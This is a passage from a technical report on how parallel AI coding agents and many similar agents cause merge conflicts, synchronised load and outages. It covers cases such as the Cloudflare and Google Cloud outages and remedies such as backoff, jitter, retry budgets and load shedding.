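They first looked for interference in real work. From 685 accepted pull requests to Django, a framework for building websites, they formed 4,262 pairs with at least one edited file in common. They kept the 417 pairs in which both changes worked from the same starting version and merged cleanly. A model of the GPT-5 class then carried out the two tasks in each pair separately. Only one of 834 runs showed interference, and it involved a single failing test. A newer model, GPT-5.5, showed none in 72 runs on the most closely linked pairs.

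The first results looked much worse because of a grading error. The researchers tested each patch alone only on its own task, but tested the merged code on both tasks. Suppose patch B breaks a test that belongs to task A. Nobody ran that test on B alone, so the failure first appeared after the merge and looked like a conflict, even though B would have failed the test without A's patch. Agents had also edited some test files, which could prevent the correct tests from being applied consistently. Nearly all the apparent interference disappeared when the researchers discarded those edits and ran the full set of tests every time.

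### Tasks designed to conflict

To check that agents can cause semantic conflicts in real code, the team chose 12 small functions from Django and wrote scripts that changed each in three ways: by renaming it, by adding a required argument, or by returning the result in a different form. GPT-5.5 had to write new code that used the function, without seeing the change. For example, phone2numeric turns the letters in a phone number into digits, and the agent had to write a version that first removed spaces and hyphens. Its code called phone2numeric by the old name, so it worked alone but failed after it was merged with the rename. Across all tasks, 105 of 108 runs showed interference.

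The researchers then repeated the runs, but sent the agent a short message describing the other change, such as a function's new name. Of these 108 runs, 89 succeeded, including all 36 in which the function returned its result in a different form. The message helped less when the other change added arguments, because the agent sometimes edited the function itself and caused a textual conflict with the script's change. An agent that learns of a change may therefore try to make it too, unless the message also tells it to leave that code alone.

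The 97% failure rate doesn't measure how often agents conflict in practice. The script always broke a function that the agent had been told to use, so an agent without the message could hardly succeed. The result from reviewed pull requests, by contrast, understates conflicts, because developers had already reconciled those changes and the selection removed any pairs with textual conflicts, about 36% of the candidates in one batch. The tests also came from the individual pull requests, so they could easily miss a problem like the stale price. A realistic estimate would need records of what parallel agents produce before anyone reviews or repairs it, which Xia and colleagues name as the next step.

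The message's success is also a best case, because the message completely and accurately described a finished change. An agent in the middle of its work may have only a plan or half a patch to share. The experiments covered only pairs of changes, and three changes can fail together even if every pair works.

### Warnings, plans and conversations between agents

Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, tested a similar conflict in which agents made both changes. One agent replaced an invoice field called amount, in dollars, with one called amountCents, in whole cents. Another, starting from the old version, wrote code to add up invoices. The agents either knew nothing of each other, received a vague warning that a teammate might be editing a file, or got a plan before they started. The plan gave the second agent the exact change to the field and set the order of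 the merges. The table shows how many runs produced a working program in each condition.

| Model | No coordination | Vague warning | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| GPT-5-Codex | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The samples are small, and Muku built the planning tool as well as the test. The plan also came earlier than the warning, contained more detail, limited which files each agent could edit and set the merge order, and the experiment cannot separate these effects. In STALE, however, a precise message alone prevented most failures, which suggests that much of the plan's benefit came from telling the agent what would change. Muku's planner can do this only if someone has declared in advance which files and interfaces each task will affect.

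In Muku's simulations with scripted agents, warnings prevented failures when the agents worked one after another, but when they worked at the same time, they had already written the conflicting code before the warnings arrived.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks built from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents add different features to the same program, working on separate copies and deciding for themselves when to message each other and what to say. The researchers then merge the patches and run the tests for both features. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features.

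Some of the other 75% failed because the patches conflicted textually or an agent got its own feature wrong, rather than because of a semantic conflict. The researchers had also chosen features that were likely to overlap. The comparison with a single agent accounts for the difficulty of the features but, unlike STALE, does not isolate failures caused by the merge.

Talking to each other reduced the agents' textual conflicts but did not significantly improve their success rate, even though they spent up to a fifth of their steps on it. Textual conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn, compared with 51.5% of other runs. Khatua and colleagues explain that agents can avoid textual conflicts by agreeing on who edits which lines, but they must also agree on what the code should do for the program to work. In one case, two agents divided up the lines but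 never discussed which values their code should use, and the result failed.

The researchers also read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly described its work and the other carried on as if it did not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, and its partner could not check because each agent saw only its own copy of the code.

Success also fell as the number of agents rose. On 46 tasks, it was 68.6% with two agents, 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each agent had the same independent chance of getting its part right, the two-agent rate would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four. The larger drop suggests that extra agents also interfered with each other, although the sample came from only three sets of tasks.

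The models in *CooperBench* are more than a year old, and newer ones may communicate better. But even a more capable model cannot account for a renamed function if the new name appears nowhere in the information available to it. All three models in Muku's experiment failed every run without the plan, and they differed only in how well they used the plan when they had it.

Merge queues run the tests again on the merged code before accepting a change. This would catch the renamed function and the invoice field, but it would catch the stale price only if some test read the same price before and after a bulk update.

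### Cloudflare's outage of November 2025

The same kind of mismatch can occur between a new change and an assumption in code already running. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had its worst outage since 2019 on 18 November 2025 (Cloudflare, 2025). All times are UTC.

1. At 11:05, engineers changed the permissions in a database cluster so that users could see details of underlying tables they could already read indirectly.
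2. Every five minutes, a program asked this cluster for the list of features used by Cloudflare's bot detector. A feature is a trait of a web request that helps a machine-learning model judge whether a bot sent it. The program's query did not specify which database to list, because only one had been visible before. It now returned duplicate rows from a second.
3. The program put the longer list into a configuration file, which Cloudflare's systems sent to every machine on the network.
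4. The bot detector reserved memory for at most 200 features and normally used about 60. The new file exceeded the limit. The code did not handle the resulting error, so the proxy, the program that passes visitors' requests on to websites, crashed.

(Doubling 60 features would give only 120, so the list must have more than tripled. Cloudflare's account says that the rows "more than" doubled.)

Engineers introduced the new permissions to one part of the cluster at a time. This usually limits the damage, but here it made the fault harder to find. The query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part of the cluster, and each file, good or bad, reached the whole network within minutes, so the network kept failing and recovering. Cloudflare's team at first suspected an attack, partly because the company's separately hosted status page happened to go down at the same time.

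At 14:24, engineers stopped production of new files. By 14:30 they had distributed an older, working file, and most traffic was flowing again. As users returned, a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded the customer dashboard from 14:40 until engineers added capacity at about 15:30. All services were back to normal at 17:06.

Vaccaro, the Cisco executive quoted earlier, describes this outage in SiliconANGLE as one system's correct output exceeding another's correct limit, and predicts the same pattern among AI agents. That description is too generous. The file had a valid format but contained duplicate entries by mistake. The limit was sensible, but the proxy should have kept using the previous file instead of crashing. An older version of the proxy kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked real visitors.

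Cloudflare said it would address these weaknesses by checking configuration files from its own systems as strictly as user input, adding more switches for turning features off across the network, and reviewing how each part of the proxy responds to errors.

Cloudflare's account mentions no AI agents, but the outage is relevant to them because the conflicting assumption was in a query that nobody was editing. A plan like Muku's, which compared only the changes in progress, would not have found the conflict.

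### The outages of November 2026

A year later, several large organisations had outages within about a week. Microsoft's came first and has the fullest public explanation. Many customers could not reach their email from 16:20 UTC on 12 November until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

The fault was in a change to the gateway servers that handle most connections to Microsoft's email service. Microsoft had made the change in July to fix an earlier problem and rolled it out over several weeks. The servers then ran without trouble for more than three months. But under heavy load, the change could make processes on a server wait for each other until the server stopped responding. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) quotes Microsoft's explanation that its load tests had used only older, weaker hardware,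 which was less prone to the problem.

On 12 November, nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service. About 15 hours earlier, an automatic switch had moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, onto the same servers. When US traffic peaked, some servers stopped responding. Microsoft's systems redirected traffic from those servers to others, which then failed too. In under two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. If the load had stayed the same, each remaining server would have received more than five times its usual share.

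Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) gives two reasons for the slow recovery. Waiting traffic overwhelmed each server as soon as engineers restarted it, much as in Google's example of a cascading failure. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change also didn't help, because the faulty change was months old. At 07:20 UTC on 13 November, engineers began installing a version that restored the earlier code, and then brought servers back in batches.

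Microsoft's explanation changed as its investigation continued. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) described two separate bugs, one that had gone unnoticed for three months and one that appeared the day before the outage. *Microsoft 365 outage* (Kelly, 2026) quoted Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, as citing "three main factors". In its final report of 20 November, Microsoft (2026) identified a single hidden defect in Windows, specific to the configuration used by the email service. Three conditions triggered it: planned maintenance that had reduced capacity, the move of Teams traffic, and peak load. The company says the servers would normally have coped with all three together.

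The defect resembles a semantic conflict because each later change was acceptable without the July fix, and the fix had caused no visible trouble without them. But the cause was a bug in one piece of code, whereas both pricing patches were correct for the program their authors had seen.

The other organisations gave much shorter explanations. Most of those in the table come from ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026).

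| Organisation | Cause given | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | work to replace copper wires with fibre-optic cables flooded an older system with data | officials |
| JPMorgan Chase | a "software bug" | the bank |
| Apple | an internal update | the company |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | security patches after the discovery of a flaw in PHP, a programming language used on many websites | the US intelligence director |

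The FAA's outage on 13 November stopped flights across the United States and led to more than 12,000 cancellations, according to Deutscher. A few days later, some of the applications used by United Airlines pilots went down for about 30 minutes.

### Did mass patching cause them?

Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, explained the outages by saying that companies were patching security flaws "on much larger scale" than before. He said officials had ruled out cyberattacks. *Jay Clayton addresses concerns amid widespread tech outages* (Price and Claman, 2026) reports that he specifically attributed the NSA's outage to patches. Deutscher adds that patching had likely increased because advanced AI models had found thousands of software flaws in the preceding months. Administrators who must install more patches in less time have less opportunity to test how each one affects other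 systems.

This mechanism is plausible, and some outside experts agree. Arun Sundararajan of New York University told ABC News that people had become dramatically better at detecting flaws but had not sped up equally in fixing them. Former security officials also warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*).

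The individual cases support it only weakly. Microsoft's fix had spread over several weeks and been in place for more than three months, so it does not look like a rushed patch. The FAA was replacing cables. Apple's "internal update" and the bank's "software bug" could involve a security patch, but neither company said so in its statement. Officials have directly linked only the NSA's outage to patching, and few details of it are public. In testimony to Congress the next day, Clayton spoke more broadly of separate outages "associated with maintenance and technical changes". Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, likewise said each had a different cause.

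The organisations have established that changes to working systems contributed to several of the outages. The idea that AI caused them indirectly by increasing the number of patches is still conjecture. To test it, researchers would need to compare the number of patches and the outages per patch before and after the surge in discovered flaws. A cluster of well-known failures in one week could also be a coincidence. Vasant Dhar, also of New York University, told ABC News that no one had "fully explained anything" except that patches had caused outages.

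None of these explanations involves an AI agent that wrote or installed a faulty change, or two patches that worked alone and failed together. *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) takes its headline from the cybersecurity writer Nicole Perlroth, who predicts more outages like these. If organisations hand more of the patching to agents, changes will arrive faster, and each agent will have even less time to learn what the others have changed.

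## Why similar agents tend to act at the same moment

A service that easily handles thousands of agents acting at different times may fail if they all act at once. Agents can synchronize without exchanging messages. The same event may start their timers, they may react to the same reading, or they may run on the same model and reach the same decision.

### Common timing

Suppose a service fails for a moment and 10,000 clients lose their connections. If each client retries exactly one second later, the service receives 10,000 requests at the same instant. If the clients spread their retries evenly over 60 seconds instead, it receives about 167 requests per second.

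A service that can handle 1,000 requests a second would use only a sixth of its capacity on 10,000 retries spread evenly over a minute. If the retries all arrived at once, it would need ten seconds to handle them. If clients time out after five seconds, half of them would then retry together a second later. Doubling the wait after each failure would give the server more time to catch up, but the clients would still retry together because they would all double their waits at the same time. They need something that makes their waits differ, such as a random delay.

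*The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages* (Floyd and Jacobson, 1994) describes an early version of the Sprite operating system in which clients checked with a file server every 30 seconds. When the server recovered from a failure, many clients went through their recovery procedures and timed out at the same time, which considerably delayed the recovery. Clocks can have the same effect. Some network traffic peaked every hour because several users fetched the latest weather map on the hour. Agents that companies schedule to run at the start of each hour would also act at the same time.

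### Routers that fell into step

Separate timers can also become synchronized over time. In 1988, Floyd and Jacobson noticed this in their laboratory's routers, the machines that direct traffic through a network. Each router used its own timer to send a routing message every 120 seconds. Within hours of engineers restarting the routers after a failure, the routers were all sending their messages at the same time.

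In one model of network routers, a router restarts its timer only after preparing its own message and processing any that arrive in the meantime. If two routers' messages overlap, each has to process the other's message first, so they restart their timers at almost the same time.

Groups of synchronised routers then tend to grow. In a simulation with 20 routers, the timer ran for about 121 seconds and each message took 0.11 seconds to process, so a lone router sent a message about every 121.1 seconds. Each router in a group of ten had to process ten messages before restarting its timer, so the group sent its messages about every 122 seconds. The group fell almost a second further behind the lone routers each round, and each lone router whose sending time it reached joined the group.

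Adding a single router could turn completely unsynchronised traffic into completely synchronised traffic, so an operator who adds machines one at a time may get no warning. Small random variations in timing did not prevent synchronisation. Routers that took 0.3 seconds to process a message would have needed at least a second of added randomness to prevent it. Floyd and Jacobson had no direct evidence that synchronised messages had caused operational problems. On one academic network, routers dropped packets every 90 seconds while they processed routing updates, but it was unclear whether the updates were synchronised.

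### Google Cloud's outage of June 2025

Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 involved both common information and common timing. Google's full incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the outage to Service Control, the software that checks whether each request to Google's services is authorised and within the customer's quota. Service Control runs separately in each region and reads its policies from a regional database, which should keep a failure in one region from spreading, but Google copied policy changes to every region within seconds.

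On 29 May, Google added code to Service Control that did not handle errors properly. The release went out region by region without trouble, because no policy yet used the new code. At about 10:45 AM Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the database. Service Control read it in every region and crashed repeatedly.

Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and had turned off the faulty code everywhere within 40. But in some of the larger regions, so many Service Control tasks restarted together that they overloaded the database they all depended on. Google calls this a "herd effect" and says the tasks did not wait for random, increasing intervals between attempts. Engineers had to slow the restarts and send some of the traffic to other databases.

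According to a preliminary report by Google (2025), all regions except us-central1 had recovered by 12:48 PM, and us-central1 took until 1:49 PM. Smaller regions recovered first, presumably because fewer tasks restarted at once. Google said it would copy data to its regions more gradually and check that its systems use randomised delays.

This outage, which no AI agent caused, affected products including an interface that other companies use to access Google's Gemini models. Agents that depended on the interface would have stopped and resumed at roughly the same times, even if they belonged to unrelated companies.

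### When everyone joins the shortest queue

Herding means many agents make the same choice because they react to the same signal. Suppose two servers can each handle 40 jobs a minute. At the start of every minute, 60 agents read both queue lengths and each add one job to the shorter queue. Server B starts with 20 jobs waiting.

| Minute | Waiting at the start | All 60 new jobs go to | Waiting at the end |
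|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 0, B: 20 | A | A: 20, B: 0 |
| 2 | A: 20, B: 0 | B | A: 0, B: 20 |
| 3 | A: 0, B: 20 | A | A: 20, B: 0 |

The shorter queue becomes the longer one as soon as the agents act. This repeats forever, although the two servers can handle 80 jobs a minute and only 60 arrive. If half the agents had chosen each server, both queues would have been empty after two minutes.

Each agent's reading was correct when the agent made its choice, but it became outdated because 59 other agents acted on it too. Checking again just before acting would therefore not have helped. More careful reasoning might not help either. An agent might expect the others to choose A and therefore choose B, but if they all reason this way, they all choose B.

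### How a common model adds to the risk

Agents that run on the same model may reach the same conclusion from the same information. Even a moderate tendency to decide alike can make overloads more common. Suppose 100 agents use a service that can handle 60 requests per round, and each agent sends a request in half of the rounds. If they decide independently, more than 60 send requests in only about 2% of rounds.

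Now suppose the agents respond to recent events in a similar way. In half of the rounds, each agent is 75% likely to send a request, and in the other half, 25% likely. Each still sends a request half the time, so its record looks the same as before. But about 75 requests now arrive in a typical busy round, and the service is overloaded in about half of all rounds.

The correlation between any two agents in this example is 0.25. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) reports almost the same correlation, between 0.22 and 0.25, among copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro in groups that also contained a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The correlation among copies of Flash-Lite was close to zero. Using the same model therefore does not by itself make agents act alike, because it also matters how predictably the model responds to what it reads.

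### Copies and mixtures in a game of avoiding the crowd

Chong and colleagues had 11 agents play a game in which each chose side A or B at the same time as the others. Agents on the less crowded side gained a point and the rest lost one. Each agent could see the winning sides, its own choices and its scores from the previous three rounds, but did not know which models the others used. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and the researchers analysed the last 50.

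At most five of 11 agents can be on the smaller side. If everyone flips a coin, about 4.1 win on average. The last column of the table shows the number of winners, converted from the researchers' average scores.

| Pro agents | Flash-Lite agents | Average score, Pro | Average score, Flash-Lite | Winners per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | – | −0.26 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 10 | −0.13 | −0.25 | 4.2 |
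| 2 | 9 | −0.26 | −0.24 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 8 | −0.27 | −0.24 | 4.1 |
| 6 | 5 | −0.46 | −0.13 | 3.8 |
| 11 | 0 | −0.40 | – | 3.3 |

Eleven copies of Flash-Lite did about as well as coin flips, and eleven copies of Pro, the more capable model, did clearly worse. A single Pro agent seemed to have an advantage over the Flash-Lite agents, but six Pro agents did much worse than the five Flash-Lite agents they played with.

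The researchers' model explains why an advantage can turn into a loss. Suppose each weaker agent chooses the side its group favours with probability ½ + ε, and each stronger agent chooses the opposite side with probability q. If stronger agents make up a share f of the population, the two groups balance when

2ε(1 − f) = (2q − 1)f, which gives f = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1).

Above this share, the stronger agents crowd the side they favour. Chong and colleagues estimated ε at 0.039 and q at 0.737, which puts the balance at a share of 0.14, or between one and two of the 11 agents. In the experiment, the advantage disappeared at a share of about 0.13. A higher q increases the loss because more of the stronger agents end up on the losing side together.

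The results come from one pair of models, with one to three runs per setting. They also don't establish whether Pro detected what the weaker agents favoured. Any rule that put all six Pro agents on the same side would produce a similar loss, because six of 11 agents are a majority whichever side they choose.

### Experiments with limited capacity

Two other experiments come closer to shared infrastructure because agents decide whether to request a limited resource. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), groups of three or four agents saw how many had requested it in recent rounds. With four agents and capacity for two, demand exceeded capacity in 72.5% of rounds with larger models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 53.8% with smaller ones, such as Claude 3 Haiku. If each agent decided by coin flip, demand would exceed capacity in 31.25% of rounds.

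The comparison with coin flips makes the agents look worse than they were, because the scoring encouraged frequent requests. An agent gained a point by making a request when demand stayed within capacity, or by holding back when demand exceeded it. If all four agents made requests with the same probability and none could gain by changing it, each would make a request in about 65% of rounds, and demand would exceed capacity in about 57%. The smaller models came close to this. The larger models did worse, but Mori and Johnson warn that the agents' assigned personalities and the method of adding randomness also varied between runs.

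Overload in this experiment can also occur without agents acting in step. Three agents told to be optimistic exceeded a capacity of one in 89% of rounds, although their choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round. A shared tendency to ask too often is enough to explain this result, because three independent agents that each made a request 80% of the time would exceed capacity about as often.

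*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) tested seven agents built on very small, old models, including GPT-2. Each run had 500 rounds, and the shared resource's capacity ranged from one to six. When capacity was below about half the number of agents, mixed populations that learned from their results overloaded the resource more often than the simplest identical agents did. Above that level, the mixed populations did better and almost eliminated overload.

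Johnson's results for identical agents are weak evidence about copies of one model, because Johnson calculated them instead of running the agents. The simplest identical agents made independent random choices, so the calculation excluded any tendency of copies to act together. When the calculation let identical agents learn, they could form a herd of all seven and did worst when capacity was scarce.

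*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested three newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in games where individual and group interests conflict. It warns that a model can rank highly on standard tests and still produce strategies that undermine cooperation in a large group. These games test willingness to cooperate, which is a different problem from herding, because agents that all try to avoid overloading a server may still choose the same alternative.

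### Can similar agents coordinate by predicting one another?

Similar agents might coordinate more easily because each can predict what the others will do. This helps when they all need to make the same choice, such as which file format to use. Chong and colleagues cite an experiment in which Sinishaw and colleagues told agents they were playing with copies of themselves. The agents did well when their interests matched, but several models did poorly when they had to choose differently from their copies.

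If two identical agents need to divide up two servers but reason from the same facts to the same conclusion, they choose the same server. Accurate predictions do not help if nothing tells the agents apart. Ballestero and colleagues, cited by Chong and colleagues, paired each of 16 models with a copy of itself. Even when the copies earned more by choosing differently, they made the same choice 27% of the time, compared with 4% for humans.

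Similarity could help agents coordinate if they can also see some difference between them. If each agent had a number, copies of one model might readily settle on the same rule, such as odd numbers using server A and even numbers using server B. The agents in Chong and colleagues' game had no such numbers, but their different past choices and scores could have helped them split up. With six Pro agents, the best possible split would have put their average score 0.36 above the Flash-Lite agents' average, but they scored 0.33 below it. Nobody told them they were playing with copies, so the experiment does not show what they could have done with that knowledge.

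In another test, each agent received a private random number to use as it liked. With six Pro agents, the correlation between them fell from 0.25 to 0.09 in a single run, but they still scored lower than the Flash-Lite agents. Only about a sixth of the Pro agents' choices seem to have followed the number.

Using models from different developers may help less than it seems. Chong and colleagues report that Ross and colleagues found the actions of different language models become more correlated as the models become more capable.

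### Evidence from deployed systems

Bengio, Clare and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that agents built on the same base model or using the same tools may have correlated failures. They say that empirical evidence of such failures in deployed systems "remains limited", but that the risk may grow as systems with several agents become more common. The experiments by Chong, Mori and Johnson do not provide that evidence because they are small games, and neither do the cases of the routers and Service Control, which were ordinary software.

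A service's operator could look for synchronised agents in its request logs. If agents independently send an average of 167 requests a second, the count should usually vary by only about 13 from one second to the next. Much larger swings would suggest a common cause. The operator would then have to find out whether the agents shared a schedule, a signal or a model, because any of these can produce the same spike.

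## Limits on how much and how fast agents may act

Agents can avoid overloading a service without communicating with each other. Each agent can slow down when its requests fail, and the service can reject work it cannot finish in time. The internet has relied on the first method since the late 1980s.

### How the internet recovered from congestion collapse

Computers on the internet send data in packets, and most use a protocol called TCP to resend packets that get lost. In October 1986, throughput between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, which are 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) describes this as the first of a series of congestion collapses.

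The cause was a kind of retry storm. A sender resent a packet if no acknowledgement arrived in time, but delays vary widely on a busy network. The recommended timer allowed for this variation only up to about 30% of the network's capacity. Above that, senders also resent packets that were merely late, and the duplicates delayed other packets.

Jacobson and Mike Karels put seven new algorithms into the TCP software of Berkeley's Unix system. One set the retransmission timer according to how much delays varied as well as their average, and another made senders wait longer after each failed transmission. With "slow-start", a new sender began with one packet in transit and doubled the number every round trip. Congestion avoidance then took over, halving the number of packets in transit when one was lost and otherwise adding one per round trip. The cuts were larger than the increases because a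 network is easy to overload and slow to recover.

In a test, four machines each sent a megabyte over the same link. Congestion avoidance reduced retransmissions from 4,000 of 11,000 packets to 89 of 8,281.

The rule works without communication between senders because packet loss depends on their combined traffic. Suppose a link can hold 40 packets, and two senders have 30 and 10 in transit when it overflows. Both halve their numbers, to 15 and 5. Ten round trips later they have 25 and 15, the link overflows again, and they halve again. The gap between them shrinks from 20 to 10 to 5.

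This example assumes that both senders lose packets at the same moment and have equal round-trip times. Real shares can stay unequal, and in the test two senders got almost twice the bandwidth of the other two. Jacobson concluded that senders could prevent overload on their own but could not ensure fair shares, because only the gateways between networks had enough information. *Random Early Detection Gateways for Congestion Avoidance* (Floyd and Jacobson, 1993) later proposed gateways that warn senders once the average queue length passes a threshold.

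The new rules also spread easily. According to Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet*, they required changes to operating systems, which only a small group of people maintained, but not to anything inside the network.

### Backoff and jitter

Clients of cloud services use a similar method for whole requests. With exponential backoff, a client doubles its maximum wait after each failure. AWS's *Retry behavior* gives the formula in the libraries that programs use to call the company's services:

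delay = random(0, 1) × min(20 s, base × 2^k),

where k is 0 for the first retry. The base is 0.05 seconds for brief faults, such as a dropped connection, and 1 second when the service reports that the client has exceeded a limit. The random factor is called jitter, and it keeps clients that failed together from retrying together.

Jitter helps less when the delays are short. In AWS's example, 1,000 clients fail at the same moment and spread their first retries over 50 milliseconds. During that time, the service still receives requests at a rate of 20,000 a second.

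Amazon also adds jitter to scheduled jobs, according to *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* in the Amazon Builders' Library. A given machine always gets the same delay, so any remaining overload follows a pattern that engineers can recognise. Companies could do the same for agents that they would otherwise start on the hour.

Backoff can keep a busy system working. Cooperative Computing Lab's *Exponential Backoff in Distributed Systems* compared ways for many clients to submit jobs to a queue. With a fixed wait between retries, throughput fell to zero beyond about 400 clients, while a method based on exponential backoff kept throughput high.

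In a long overload, however, backoff helps only if it reduces the total amount of work (Brooker, 2022, *What is Backoff For?*). If a client finishes one request before starting the next, each delay also postpones its later requests, so it sends fewer. This is why backoff works for TCP. But if a million people each visit a website once a day, making some of them wait does not stop the others from arriving. The postponed retries form a hidden queue, which can delay recovery after the overload ends.

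An AI agent that waits for each reply before sending its next request sends requests more slowly when the shared system slows down. But if a company starts a new agent for every incoming bug report, new agents keep adding requests however long the earlier ones wait.

### Retry budgets

A retry budget limits retries to a share of a client's traffic. According to Google's *Handling Overload*, each of the company's clients attempts a request at most three times and stops retrying once retries reach 10% of its requests. The table shows the load on the lowest layer of a service when every request fails and users send 1,000 new requests a second.

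| Layers that retry | Three attempts per layer | With a 10% budget in each layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 27,000 | about 1,330 |
| 5 | 243,000 | about 1,610 |

The Amazon Builders' Library uses the example of a five-layer system to argue that only one layer should retry failed requests. At Google, a layer that has given up on a request can return an error meaning that the layer above should not retry it.

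AWS's libraries limit retries with a token bucket, a counter that starts at 500. A retry uses 14 tokens after a brief fault and 5 after a rate-limit error. A successful retry returns its tokens, and a request that succeeds the first time adds one. When the tokens run out, the library stops retrying and reports errors. Some older libraries had no standard quota. AWS raised the number of tokens used by most retries from 5 to 14 so that clients would stop sooner in an outage. The new settings became the default on 10 November 2026, although AWS says availability varies by library.

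These limits weaken when many small clients share the traffic, because each client keeps its own count. If every request fails, a client with a full bucket can make about 35 retries. An agent that makes ten calls and then exits needs at most 20 retries, so a thousand such agents would retry as if they had no quota. Brooker (2022), in *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, found the same effect when he simulated a fixed amount of traffic divided among 10, 100 and 1,000 clients.

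An agent can also get past the quota by calling the tool again after the library stops retrying. The library treats this call as a new request, and the quota never delays first attempts. AWS describes a related problem in programs that poll a queue in a continuous loop. Once the quota ran out, errors would come back immediately and the loop would speed up, so the libraries now wait before returning an error from polling operations.

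Google's clients can hold back first attempts too. Each client counts the requests R that its program tried to make in the last two minutes and the number A that the service accepted. It then blocks a new request with probability

max(0, (R − 2A) / (R + 1)).

If the service accepted 300 of 1,000 requests, the client blocks about 40% of new ones before they reach the network. Rewording a request does not get around this, because the client counts every request. Google warns that the method may work badly for clients that send requests only occasionally, since they have little information about the state of the service.

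### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a client-side component that stops all calls to a service once failures pass a threshold and lets them through again later. It takes more load off a failing service than a retry budget does, but it can cut off a service that is partly working.

Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, gives the example of a database that keeps names from A to H on one server, I to R on a second and S to Z on a third. If the first server is overloaded, tripping a circuit breaker relieves it but also blocks requests that the other two could have answered. If each server receives a third of all requests, tripping the breaker raises the failure rate from one third to 100%.

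Circuit breakers also work poorly when each client makes only a few calls, because each has little data on whether the service is failing. In Brooker's simulation, breakers tripped too early when many clients shared the traffic. The Amazon Builders' Library favors token buckets, partly because a breaker switches between two modes, which makes it hard to test and can lengthen recovery.

### Turning work away at the server

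A service cannot count on every client to behave well, so it needs limits of its own.

| Mechanism | What the server checks | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | how much each sender has used | refuses requests above an allowance | many senders can overload it while each stays within its allowance |
| Load shedding | its own load, such as processor use | refuses the least important work first | it starts too late, or refusals use up the capacity |
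| Priority for new requests | whether a request is marked as a retry | serves first attempts first | clients do not mark their retries |
| Queue limit | how many requests are waiting | refuses new ones when the queue is full | a long queue fills with expired requests, and a short one turns away harmless bursts |

A queue is too long if requests at the back time out before the server reaches them, as happened in the earlier simulation, where the queue had room for 150 requests.

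Google assigns each request one of four levels of importance for load shedding. Any calls a service makes to answer the request inherit its level. An operator could give background agents a low level, so that their work stops before it delays people waiting for an answer. Separate software would have to set the level, since an agent could otherwise mark its own task as critical.

Engineers disagree about whether new requests should get priority over retries. Slides published by USENIX recommend that clients mark their retries so that the server can choose what to drop. Google's servers treat new requests and retries alike, because usually only a few of the company's machines are overloaded and a retry will probably reach one with spare capacity. That reasoning fails when the whole service is overloaded, so Google's servers then check how many times clients have already tried recent requests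 and, if many are retries, tell clients to stop retrying.

An overloaded service can also let more agents finish their tasks by consistently refusing the same clients instead of refusing requests at random. If it refuses half of all requests at random, an agent that needs ten calls completes only about one task in 1,000 without retrying. If it always refuses the same half of its clients, the other half can work normally. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* lists this approach as one way to handle overload.

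### Why refusals must not cause retries

Refusing a request also takes work. Google notes that refusing a simple in-memory lookup takes almost as much work as answering it. A server can therefore spend most of its capacity refusing requests if clients retry them.

Suppose a server can do 1,000 units of work a second. Answering a request takes one unit, and refusing it takes 0.2. If 1,200 new requests arrive each second, the result depends heavily on what clients do after a refusal.

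| Clients' response to a refusal | Requests arriving per second | Requests answered per second |
|---|---|---|
| give up | 1,200 | 950 |
| make up to three attempts | about 3,060 | about 485 |
| retry within a 10% budget | 1,320 | 920 |

When clients try each request up to three times, the server uses more than half its capacity on refusals and answers about half as many requests as it would if clients did not retry.

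Refusing a request uses computing resources, so operators can move that work off the machines that serve requests. In June 2026, GitHub reported that its gateway made about 97% of API rate-limiting decisions, so those decisions no longer competed for resources with the processes that serve requests.

Limits also have to be set at the right level. On 26 August 2026, a burst of events overloaded a database behind GitHub's automated jobs. GitHub had no automatic way to reduce incoming work, and its engineers at first set manual limits that were slightly too high to protect the database. They then had to raise the limits slowly to avoid overloading it again. Limits can also be too low during recovery. According to GitHub, internal rate limits on 6 August slowed its work through the backlog until engineers raised them.

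### Limits on changes to a system

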